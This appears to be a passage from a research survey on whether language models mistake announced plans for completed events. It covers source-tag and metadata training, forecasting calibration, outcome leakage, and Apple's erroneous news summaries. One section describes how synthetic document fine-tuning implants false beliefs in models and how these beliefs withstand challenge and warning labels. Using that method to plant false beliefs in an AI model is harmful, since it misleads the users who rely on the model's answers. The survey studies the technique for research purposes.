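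These percentages don't measure whether models confuse plans with outcomes. The scoring counts any correct future date as leaked knowledge. That makes sense for the study's example, the 2018 rescue of a football team from a cave in Thailand, because nobody could have known that date a month earlier. But for an election or a royal wedding, it would penalise a model for correctly recalling the published schedule.

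## Training experiments on whether models learn the standing of a source

The recall tests described so far do not establish what caused an error, because the researchers did not choose the training text. In other experiments, researchers choose the text, add a sign of how far it can be trusted, keep the rest the same, and compare the model's answers afterwards.

A sign of a source's standing could change how strongly a model learns a claim, so that it learns more from an encyclopedia than from a rumour site. Or the model could learn the claim and the sign together, and later answer that "according to a press release, the factory was due to open on 1 June". Models need to learn the two together for announcements, because a press release is good evidence of a plan. A model that merely learned less from press releases might avoid the mistaken belief that the factory opened, but it would also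 fail to learn that the opening was planned.

### Tags for reliable and unreliable text

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on definitions of invented aliases for famous people, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. One tag marked reliable definitions, which always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text (for example, "What did xyz do?" was answered "Queen"), and the other marked unreliable definitions, which never agreed with them.

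The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but on no questions about them. The tag was now the only clue to whether a definition was accurate. The model answered more questions correctly about aliases that had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and was greater in larger models.

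However, the model did not seem to keep the tag with the claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to identify which tag had accompanied an alias's definition. The probe failed with the standard order, in which the tag came before the alias, but succeeded when the alias came first. So a model can learn more from one source than another without keeping a usable record of where each claim came from, and a small change in word order can determine whether it keeps one.

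In another variation, the researchers made 5 per cent of the definitions with the reliable tag wrong and 5 per cent of those with the unreliable tag right. The model still learned the wrong definitions with the reliable tag better than the right ones with the unreliable tag, even though other training text contradicted the wrong definitions. If models treat announcements the same way, a company's record of nearly always keeping its promises could make them overlook reports of the few plans that failed.

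Contrary to this pattern, when the researchers asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain why.

*Taken out of context* (2023) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on conflicting sources. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave different descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions, each matching one outlet's. The researchers varied how often the unsourced descriptions matched TechNews, then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

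| Share of unsourced descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was 75 per cent reliable, GPT-3 followed it far more often than that. This is sensible when a model must give one answer and has no other evidence, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example. But if three-quarters of announced factories open, a model that did the same would say "opened" about almost every announced factory.

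### Useful text and repeated text

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of several sizes from scratch, using the GPT-2 architecture. The training text was invented biographies with details such as birthdays and employers. One-eighth of the text was "useful" and covered each person 100 times. The rest was "junk" about people drawn from a pool so large that most of them never appeared. They measured how many bits of information about the people in the useful text a model stored per parameter.

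Training on the junk as well reduced this capacity by a factor of up to 20 compared with training on the useful text alone. Adding the same special marker to the start of every useful biography limited the reduction to a factor of about 2, although nobody told the models what the marker meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding the marker to putting Wikipedia's domain name before each of its paragraphs.

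"Useful" here means frequently repeated. The junk biographies were no less true than the others, so the experiment does not show that models learn to favour truth. For announced plans, the effect could even be harmful, because reworded press releases repeat the planned opening date, and a marker on the outlets that publish them might help the model learn that date.

### Web addresses in pretraining

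Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested the idea on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), using models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. They put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the last 10 per cent, so that the model would also work without it. They computed the training loss only on the page's text.

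The main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. It averaged 56.7 per cent on ten standard tests. Ordinary training averaged 55.7 on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5. But ordinary training on more text, or on better-selected text, also raised it to 37.8, so the gain may have little to do with learning which sites are reliable.

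Replacing each domain name with a random string gave the same average score of 56.7. Gao and colleagues conclude that the names help mainly by grouping pages from the same source. The model can still learn what each group is like. It got 60.9 per cent right on a common-sense test when the address of a trivia site came before the questions, and 53.6 per cent when the address was that of the message board 4chan.

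Later work found limits to these benefits. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) points out that Gao and colleagues' gains vary between tasks and that the added names do not lower the pretraining loss. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained metadata speeds up pretraining but coarse categories make no noticeable difference. A label with two values, "announcement" and "outcome report", would be very coarse, so it might not speed up training. It could still help a model distinguish plans from outcomes, but none of these experiments measured that.

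A domain name is also the wrong label for distinguishing plans from events, because the same site can publish both announcements and outcome reports. Each page's date would be more informative. Gao and colleagues mention earlier work that trained models with timestamps.

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) is the most direct attempt to train a model to remember where a claim came from. Each document in the pretraining corpus receives a unique identifier. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer questions and cite the identifier of the supporting document. The test uses pretraining documents that were left out of the fine-tuning examples, so the model has to recall links it saw only in pretraining.

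A correct identifier would let a user look up the press release behind the answer "1 June" and see that it dates from March. But the model could cite the right press release and still say that the factory opened. A test of whether models distinguish plans from events would have to score the identifier and the claim separately.

### Implanting claims with synthetic documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, one model writes thousands of documents that treat a claim as true, and researchers train another model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The training data for each claim mixed 40,000 of these documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

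By "belief", Slocum and colleagues mean that an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. They measured this in three ways:

- **Use in other tasks.** After learning that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), does the model write that temperature into code for a smart oven?
- **Resistance to challenge.** Does the model keep to the claim when a prompt warns that its training included something false, or when another model argues against it for four turns?
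- **Internal values.** Can a probe distinguish the implanted claim from true statements?

The results depended on how plausible the claim was.

| Kind of claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold; a strict probe could not tell any of these claims from true ones |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold; the probe missed three of five |
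| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly took hold, but the probe could detect it |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge |

The strict probe results come from a separate test that implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The results for events after the cutoff need some caution because the original model already rated many of the false versions as likely. The fine-tuned model also declined to answer about 20 per cent of the open-ended questions about these events, and the scores exclude those questions.

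A claim that a factory opened on schedule is among the most plausible claims that could be implanted in a model. A model would probably learn it easily from documents that stated it as fact, typically after 2,000 to 10,000 of them. But the synthetic documents present their claims as fact, whereas an announcement states only that something is planned.

Putting a claim in the prompt has a weaker effect than training a model on it. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, models often abandoned prompted claims when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model specifically to accept facts given in its prompt, but it still abandoned them more easily in long conversations than models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents per fact. A false opening date learned in training may therefore be harder to correct than one a user pastes into the prompt.

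### Labels that a model ignores

Slocum and colleagues also varied the apparent credibility of the documents. Training instilled the claims equally well whether the documents attributed them to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody. The apparent conflict with the tag results arises because other training text in the tag experiments showed which tag to trust. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, the documents all supported the same claim, so training gave the model little basis for treating sources differently.

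The researchers began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened belief in obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims, even though the models easily recognised the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) found much the same in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Strongly worded statements before and after each document said that none of it had happened. Penman also tested Goggles, a set of small networks that alter the training updates so that the model learns a document's content as fiction. The table shows the percentage of answers that identified the claims as fictional.

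| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents labelled as false | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Goggles, documents without labels | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |

Goggles brought a consistent improvement, but the labels did not. One version of Goggles taught the model to attribute the content to a particular source, a safety evaluation by Redwood Research. So the model can store a claim together with its standing, but ordinary fine-tuning on labelled documents did not teach it to. Nobody appears to have tried Goggles with the standing "planned, outcome unknown".

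These failures are a reason to doubt that a label at the top of a press release would be enough, but they are weaker evidence about the press release itself. Penman's documents stated throughout that Sheeran had won, with denials only at the beginning and end. In a press release, the future tense is part of the claim, since every sentence about the opening uses wording like "will open" or "plans to open". The model has to learn that wording to predict the sentences well, whereas it can predict most of a labelled document without using the label.

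### The factory in three versions

No published experiment appears to have trained a model only on announcements of an event and then asked it whether the event took place. The closest work teaches models to check dates. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on critiques like the one about the torch relay. This reduced leaks of later knowledge by an average of 42 and 38 percentage points, but the experiment did not vary whether the training text contained an event's outcome.

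A simple experiment would do that with, say, 300 invented factories. The researchers would write announcements for all of them and assign each factory at random to one of three versions:

| Version | Training text | Correct answer to "Did the factory open?" |
|---|---|---|
| Announced only | Press releases and previews of an opening on 1 June | The company planned to open it on 1 June; the outcome is unknown |
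| Announced and opened | The same, plus reports that it opened on 14 September | Yes, on 14 September |
| Announced and cancelled | The same, plus reports that the company abandoned it | No |

The factory has to open on a different day from the one announced. Otherwise, a model that answers "1 June" could have learned the date from either the announcement or the report of the opening. Unrelated articles about the company would make up the difference in length between the versions. Repeating the training with the versions swapped would show whether some factories sound more likely to open.

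After training, the researchers would tell the model that it is now December and ask about each factory without showing it any documents. They would first check that it had learned the plan, because a model that hadn't could also answer "I don't know". They would also ask "When did the factory open?", which presupposes an opening, and set tasks like those of Slocum and colleagues, such as planning deliveries to the site.

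The original model would answer the same questions with the announcements in its prompt. Comparing the two shows how much of the error arises in training:

added error = share answered "opened" from training − share answered "opened" from the prompt

Suppose the fine-tuned model labels 60 of the 100 factories in the announced-only version as opened, while the original model labels about 5 that way when given the announcements. The fine-tuned model's error rate is about 55 percentage points higher, a difference far too large to be due to chance with 100 factories.

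That would be strong evidence of conflation. It would also be strong evidence if the model gave "1 June" as the opening date of factories that opened in September, or answered "yes" for cancelled factories despite reports of the cancellation. The evidence would be even stronger if adding more announcements, with no new outcome reports, made these answers more common.

The opposite result would require the model to recall the plan in all three versions, give the correct outcome only where the training text contains one, and answer "yes" for the factories that opened.

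If most factories with a known outcome in the training text opened, the model may reasonably guess that the others did too, which makes its answers harder to interpret. The researchers could ask for a probability and repeat the experiment with different proportions of openings and cancellations. The model is forecasting if it answers "probably, but I have no report of it" and its probabilities follow those proportions, but not if it states that a factory opened on 1 June and describes the ceremony.

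Further runs could compare "will open" with "plans to open", or label each announcement with its date and type. Existing experiments don't settle what would happen. Plausible claims take hold easily and warning labels have failed, which suggests that models could confuse plans with events. But there is good reason to expect less confusion than in the Sheeran experiment, because every announcement is worded as future.

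### What fine-tuning can show about pretraining

Because the researchers assign the versions at random, this experiment could show that a missing outcome report causes a particular model to give a wrong answer. It would not measure how often models make this mistake about real events.

When a model trained on synthetic documents says that a factory opened, part of the reason may be that the training made the factory unusually prominent. Ten thousand synthetic documents of the usual length contain about 5 million tokens on a single claim, while a real factory may have a handful of articles in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Slocum and colleagues found that such narrow training makes models bring up the implanted claim even when a question is only distantly related. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this but did not remove it.

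Fine-tuning also starts with a model that has already learned how people write about plans and, usually, when to decline a question. In pretraining, a model learns these things from the same text as the plans themselves. Synthetic documents are more consistent with one another than real coverage, which includes corrections, job advertisements and passing references to a factory in operation.

A negative result would also have limits, because a model that kept plans and outcomes apart after thousands of clear announcements might still confuse them when it had learned very little about each plan. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store much less information per parameter when facts appear 100 times in training than when they appear 1,000 times. A model might retain a factory's name and a date but not whether the date was planned or actual.

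Varying the number of documents per factory from a few to several thousand would show whether this happens. A stronger test would be to train a model from scratch with documents about the invented factories scattered through its corpus. Gao and colleagues ran controlled pretraining experiments with models of 1.6 billion parameters, so such a test is feasible at that scale, although its results might not carry over to much larger models.

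## Forecasting experiments and the weight given to announcements

How far an announcement should raise a forecast depends on how often people carry out plans of that kind. Measuring this rate requires listing the plans before their outcomes are known and checking each one afterwards.

### Completion rates in three fields

Companies have announced far more green hydrogen plants than they have opened. These plants make hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2025) tracked 190 projects scheduled for 2023. By 2021, companies had announced 4.3 gigawatts (GW) of new capacity for 2023, but only 0.3 GW, or 7 per cent, was running on time.

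The 7 per cent figure overstates the success of the early announcements, since almost none of the capacity announced by 2021 started on schedule. About 86 per cent was late and 14 per cent disappeared from later versions of the database, so most of the 0.3 GW came from projects that companies added to the 2023 schedule afterwards. Committed funding helped only a little. Of the capacity listed in 2022 that had a final investment decision or was already under construction, 8 per cent opened on time.

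Most of these projects were late rather than cancelled, so the share completed by the promised date is close to zero, while the share that will ever be completed is still unknown. IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation*, a later summary by Ueckerdt, gives a similar on-time rate of 4 per cent from 2025 data, with 0.5 GW delivered of the 12.5 GW announced a year earlier. Yet total capacity had grown by more than 50 per cent a year over five years. A forecaster could therefore be right to doubt nearly every opening date even though projects were being built.

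At the other extreme, most announced company mergers go through. Lin and Ricks (2026), in *How Deals Die*, collected 5,058 signed agreements to buy American public companies between 1996 and 2020. They call a deal "broken" if it fails to close on the financial terms first agreed. In a post about the paper, they report that about 9 per cent of deals break in calm periods and about 12 per cent in turbulent markets. Some broken deals still close at a different price, so the share that close at all is higher than these figures imply. In another study, which covered 25 years and was reported by the trade publication CFO, 11.1 per cent of announced purchases of public companies failed, compared with 3.7 per cent for private companies.

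Merger announcements are more reliable partly because the parties usually sign a contract first, though the contract's terms affect whether the deal goes through as agreed. Before 2008, many private equity buyers could walk away by paying a modest fee, and they left or renegotiated 11.5 per cent of their deals. Sellers then stopped offering this easy exit, and the figure fell to 1 per cent for deals announced between 2008 and 2020. The headline "Fund agrees to buy company" may have been worded the same way in both periods.

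*Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators* (Muthiah, Huang and colleagues, 2016) examined 288 protests and found advance notice of 225, or 78 per cent. This figure is easily confused with a completion rate, which is the share of announced protests that took place. The 288 protests can't be used to calculate that rate because they exclude any that the organisers called off.

The record of their computer system is a better guide. It searched news and social media in Latin America for plans to protest and issued alerts. In March 2014, 73 per cent of its alerts matched a protest that newspapers reported, with 99 per cent matching in Venezuela and 36 per cent in Argentina. These figures only roughly measure how often planned protests took place. An alert could go unmatched because organisers cancelled, the program extracted the wrong place or date, or no newspaper covered a small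 march. Since a match could be up to 300 kilometres away, some alerts in Venezuela, where protests were then frequent, may have matched a different protest from the one announced.

| Plan | Counts as carried out if | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Green hydrogen capacity scheduled for 2023 | It was running in 2023 | 7% |
| Protests in Latin America, March 2014 | Newspapers reported a protest near the expected place and date | 73% |
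| Signed purchases of US public companies, 1996–2020 | The deal closed on its original terms | About 88–91% |

Collecting such figures is laborious even where good records seem to exist. Lin and Ricks compared their files with a widely used commercial database, which listed 344 of their deals as completed after a price increase. In 247 of those, the parties had never changed the agreed price. Often the buyer had made several offers before anyone signed.

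### What misplaced trust costs

Researchers usually score probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

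Suppose people carry out 40 per cent of a certain kind of plan. A forecaster who trusts every announcement and always says 90 per cent scores

0.4 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.004 + 0.486 = 0.49

One who always says 40 per cent scores

0.4 × (0.4 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.144 + 0.096 = 0.24

The trusting forecaster does about twice as badly, and much worse than somebody who says 50 per cent every time. In general, if *c* is the completion rate and the forecaster always gives the same probability *p*, the expected score is

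*c*(1 − *c*) + (*p* − *c*)²

A forecaster can get below the first term only by distinguishing plans that are more likely to be completed from those that are less likely. The second term is the penalty for using the wrong completion rate. The next table applies the formula to completion rates like those for hydrogen and mergers, and to the 40 per cent example.

| Constant forecast | 7% are carried out | 40% are carried out | 90% are carried out |
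|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

A model that treats all announcements alike will therefore forecast some kinds badly. Making it more sceptical of every announcement would improve its hydrogen forecasts but worsen its merger forecasts.

### More news, higher forecasts

Many forecasting systems search the news before they answer. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found that searching made two small models less accurate. The 500 questions came from prediction platforms, and the answer was "yes" for only 15 per cent of them. For each question, the model wrote search queries, rated the articles it found for relevance, summarised the best ones and made five forecasts. The system then took the median. The articles came from an archive of 17.4 million and predated the forecast.

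| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no news | 33% | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with news | 49% | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with news and the "calibrated" prompt | 39% | 0.184 |
| Hermes-3-8B, no news | 42% | 0.192 |
| Hermes-3-8B, with news | 48% | 0.226 |
| Always 15% | 15% | 0.127 |
| Prediction market prices | | 0.074 |

Both models already expected too many events to happen, and the news made this worse because the models raised their forecasts for nearly everything. The articles did contain some useful information, since they made the models slightly better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't.

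Lu and Zhang also report that the average forecast rose from 20 per cent with no retrieved articles to 46 per cent with three to five. This difference probably overstates the effect of the articles, since questions with no relevant coverage may concern less likely events. The rise from 33 to 49 per cent is a fairer measure because it comes from the same 500 questions with and without news.

Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Lu and Zhang added five artificial articles per question that gave equal weight to both outcomes. Balanced coverage should leave the average forecast roughly unchanged, but Qwen's average rose by 4 percentage points, or by 7 with the calibrated prompt.

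That prompt was meant to correct the problem. It stated that most questions of this kind end in "no" and that "news coverage discussing a possibility is not evidence that it will happen". It instructed the model to rely heavily on base rates (how often similar events happen), to be sceptical of speculation and single-source reports, and to move far from the base rate only for concrete, confirmed developments.

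Qwen's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184, but the prompt may not explain all of the improvement, because this version of the system also used a stricter relevance filter and kept at most five articles instead of ten. It still did worse than the same model with no news, and worse than a forecaster who always said 15 per cent. The prompt's advice would also be bad in some fields. For example, news that two companies have signed a merger agreement is strong evidence that the merger will happen.

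The score also improved, to 0.222, when the system made a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any article, and took the median. Reading the articles one at a time prevents the system from treating similar reports as independent confirmations, which matters if ten outlets have reworded one press release.

Most of the study concerns fabricated articles, which could shift the forecasts substantially. The shift was almost the same whether the researchers labelled an article as coming from a major news agency, an obscure website or an outlet common in the archive. The models responded to the content and ignored the publisher. Slocum and colleagues found much the same when they trained models on documents with different attributions. Lu and Zhang tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be more discerning.

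### Rumours and recent headlines

News has had mixed effects on larger models' forecasts. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 prediction-market questions about events from January to July 2025, with 25 questions in each of six subject areas. The models answered each question once on its own and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question's creation date. The table shows each model's accuracy averaged over the six areas.

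| Model | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 59% |

These changes amount to three to six questions per model, so chance could explain any of them. The differences between subjects are larger. News raised the four models' average accuracy on finance from 47 to 59 per cent and lowered it on entertainment from 63 to 49 per cent.

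Karkar and Chopra read the models' explanations to find out why news sometimes made forecasts worse. They call one recurring error "rumour overweighting". In their example, the model had to forecast whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150 per cent by the end of June. Without news, it answered "no" with a confidence of 0.85, citing precedent and the difficulty of making such a policy. After reading headlines from April and May in which a rise to 150 per cent was "likely", it answered "yes" with a confidence of 0.65. The tariffs did not reach that level by the deadline.

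The model treated talk of a policy as if the policy were nearly in force. This resembles trusting an announcement too much, though the headlines were weaker evidence than an announcement because they reported only a possibility. In another example, a model changed a correct "no" to a wrong "yes" on whether the S&P 500 would pass 6,050, after reading about record highs and analysts' raised targets. Karkar and Chopra attribute that mistake to the model giving recent news more weight than longer trends. They don't report how often either error occurred.

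Their Brier scores are less reliable than their accuracy figures. On geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 got 88 per cent of answers right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its confidence figures were probabilities of "yes" that agreed with its answers, each right answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The model probably sometimes gave its confidence in the answer "no", which the scoring then treated as a probability of "yes".

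*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) used prediction markets on whether Russian forces would capture particular places in Ukraine, a subject on which newspapers report many expected events that don't happen. Only 3 of 65 such markets ended in "yes". When English-language news moved a model's forecast towards capture, the move was wrong 64 to 72 per cent of the time. The study generally used market prices as its standard, which were 3.5 percentage points too high on average, so the news may have been even more misleading than these figures suggest.

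### Models that lean towards "no"

An older experiment seems to show the opposite bias. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on questions from a prediction market for Google employees, each asking whether something would happen by a certain date. The researchers set the forecast date at 1 August 2022, just after the model's training data ended, which left 78 open questions in the main set.

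With a basic prompt, PaLM 2 had a Brier score of 0.122, better than the employees' market at 0.133 (lower is better). Pratt and colleagues suspected that the model did well only because it gave low probabilities and most of the answers were "no", so they calculated the Brier score separately for events that happened and events that didn't, and averaged the two.

| | PaLM 2, basic prompt | Employees' market |
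|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 0.341 | 0.259 |
| Events that did not happen | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| Average of the two | 0.196 | 0.175 |

The employees did better on this measure, but it is a poor guide to how much trust announcements deserve because it treats success and failure as equally common. If 7 per cent of projects open on time, a forecaster who always gives a 7 per cent chance would score 0.43, which is worse than the 0.25 scored by one who always gives a 50 per cent chance.

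The researchers then reversed the questions, asking for example whether a candidate would *not* become president. PaLM 2 gave the original events an average probability of 25 per cent and their opposites about 60 per cent. The two should add up to 100 per cent but come to about 85. The model therefore tended to give low probabilities however the question was worded, which is different from doubting that plans will succeed. The published scores imply that roughly a quarter of the events happened, so its 25 per cent average was also about right, whereas the employees' average forecast was 33 per cent.

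PaLM 2 gave higher probabilities when the prompt asked it to explain its reasons first. Nako and Jatowt (2025), in *Navigating Tomorrow*, found a similar effect in several models from 2023 and early 2024. They asked the models whether events were likely to happen. Half were real events from news stories, and half were invented by Llama 2, one of the models tested. When the prompt also asked for reasons, the models judged more of the real events likely, but also more of the invented ones. Invented events are an easier test than cancelled plans, which had real organisers, dates and publicity.

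Most newer models lean towards optimism. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models from eight providers and found 14 of them optimistic, with scores from +4.2 to +16.6 on its measure of bias. The two exceptions were Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, at −5.1 and −7.7. An optimistic model would probably overestimate how many factories open on time, but optimism isn't quite the same as trust in announcements, since companies also announce closures and redundancies.

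The bias disappeared in all 16 models when the scenario stated the base rate, because they repeated the number. It returned when they had to work out a probability themselves. This fits a result from Pratt and colleagues, who found that PaLM 2's Brier score worsened from 0.122 to 0.156 when they asked it to estimate a base rate before forecasting. A forecasting system for hydrogen projects may therefore do better if its users supply the measured completion rate than if they only remind the model that base rates matter.

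### Questions about deadlines and launches

Many existing forecasting questions concern planned events, though the studies described here don't score announced plans separately. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a question from 12 December 2023 about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from orbit by June 2024. The forecaster may use only what was known on that day. The market settled the question as "yes" on 14 March 2024.

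Some tests of planned events leave out the possibility that the plan fails. *Time-R1* (2025) asks a model to predict the month of an event from a news headline and summary, but the prompt tells it to assume that the event "definitely will occur", so it may not answer that there will be no event. A model that treats every announced plan as certain could still score well, because the score only measures how well it estimates timing.

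*Forecasting Sales Delay through Time-aware Analysis of Sales Events in Textual Reports* (2026) deals more directly with late plans. Two Qwen3 models read written sales reports and predicted delays, mostly by doing arithmetic with the dates in the reports. They made larger errors when the researchers switched off their step-by-step reasoning, and even with it they did worse than a simpler method based on features of the reported events. Calculating from the dates is a sensible start, but they often reflect what the seller hopes will happen.

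Scheduled decisions raise a further difficulty, because a question may depend on when the news comes out. The US Food and Drug Administration sets a target date for deciding on each new drug application. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes a forecasting system that builds up advice for itself from past questions, including one about a decision due on Saturday 26 September 2026. Its advice is to estimate separately whether each outcome will occur and whether anyone will announce it by the deadline:

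chance of "yes" = chance of the outcome × chance that it is public by the deadline, if it occurs

If approval is 80 per cent likely and 90 per cent of approvals become public in time, the forecast should be 72 per cent. According to the system's notes, approvals usually become public the same day, while rejections and extensions often come out later. No news on the day after the target date would then be a bad sign, but no news before it would mean little. The same uneven coverage of good and bad outcomes affects training text, though here it occurs over days.

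### When the model may already know the outcome

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events whose outcomes are not yet known and wait for the results. Since this takes months, researchers often test models on past events and try to keep the outcomes from them. If a model learns the outcomes anyway, its scores no longer measure how much weight it gives to announcements.

Some of language models' apparent forecasting skill comes from having seen the outcomes in training. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a language model transcripts of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 and asked for the risks each company faced in 2020. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8 per cent of the answers, although it did not exist when the calls took place. A model also picked the winners of very close American congressional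 elections from the candidates' biographies with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy, when nobody should be able to do much better than chance.

Instructing the model not to use later information didn't eliminate the problem. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that such instructions work fairly well when a question asks directly about a later event, but poorly when the event only affects the answer. For example, a model might decline to say whether a factory opened, yet still forecast the region's employment as if it had.

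Knowledge of later events can also leak in through a search engine. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search limited to January to September 2024 that returned a page mentioning a Nobel Prize announced in October. The page had an old date but newer content. A company could similarly update its page about a planned factory after the factory opens.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a tester in December 2026 collects questions that already have an answer, and one of them is "Will the factory open by 2030?" The answer is almost certainly "yes", because a delay would leave the question unsettled until 2030. A model that answers "yes" whenever a plan has been announced would therefore get it right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in a well-known set by Halawi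 and colleagues had settled early in this way. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a similar bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from misplaced trust, since both can produce the same answer. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, and it normally said it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered that there was "a planned meeting" and then that the two men "met on November 15, 2023". They did meet that day. The model may have learned this from text written after its official cutoff. But in October newspapers had discussed a possible visit, so it may instead have guessed the date and reported a planned meeting as one that had happened.

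An invented example shows how large the effect on a test could be. Of 100 past plans, people carried out 40. When the outcome is unavailable, one model relies on the announcement and gives the plan a 90 per cent chance, while another gives it 40 per cent, which matches the actual rate. If outcomes leak to both models, each gives 100 or 0 per cent for any plan whose outcome it has.

| Model | Outcomes it knows | Average forecast | Brier score |
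|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | None | 90% | 0.49 |
| Trusting | Half of the successes and half of the failures | 65% | 0.245 |
| Sensible | None | 40% | 0.24 |
| Sensible | All of the successes and none of the failures | 64% | 0.096 |

Leaked outcomes hide the trusting model's fault by making its score almost as good as the sensible model's score with no leak. They also make the sensible model look trusting by raising its average forecast to 64 per cent. The last row is an extreme case, but a milder version is likely wherever successes get more coverage than failures. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* reports a possible real case of leakage improving a score. The one model that its researchers marked as contaminated beat the baseline under every condition in which they tested it.

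Newer systems take stronger precautions. The search tool in *AlphaBet* (2026), a forecasting agent, blocks articles published after the forecast date. Lu and Zhang went further and dated each article by when a web crawler collected it, rather than by its printed date, because the printed dates in their archive ran from 1995 to 2029. All their questions were from after the models' training cutoffs. These two precautions make it hard to explain Qwen's higher forecasts by leaked outcomes, especially as 85 per cent of the events never happened.

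## Errors in deployed systems and what they mean for honesty

Errors like those in the experiments also occur in products people use every day. The best-documented cases come from news summaries and chatbots, where someone saved the exact wording and date.

### A darts final reported before it was played

On Friday 3 January 2025, some iPhone users saw a notification that began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". Littler, a darts player, was not due to play the final until that evening. Apple's AI software wrote the line from a BBC story about Littler winning his semi-final the night before, according to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*.

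The software condenses several missed alerts into one message. The other two items in this message were accurate, including one about South Korean investigators calling off an attempted arrest. So the same message correctly reported an abandoned attempt and wrongly reported an unplayed final as if it had taken place. On the same day, the software's summary of alerts from the BBC's sport app correctly reported that Littler was facing Michael van Gerwen in the final, but the next item falsely said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

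The Littler alert seems to treat a planned event as done, but it could also have come from dropping a word. The source reported his semi-final win, and "won his PDC World Championship semi-final" without its last word becomes a claim that he won the whole tournament. The Nadal error may also have come from misdescribing a real event, since its source seems to have been a story about a different tennis player. A summary that turned a press release's "The factory will open on 1 June" into "The factory opened" would be clearer evidence of confusion between plans and outcomes, because the press release contains no completed event that the software could have misdescribed.

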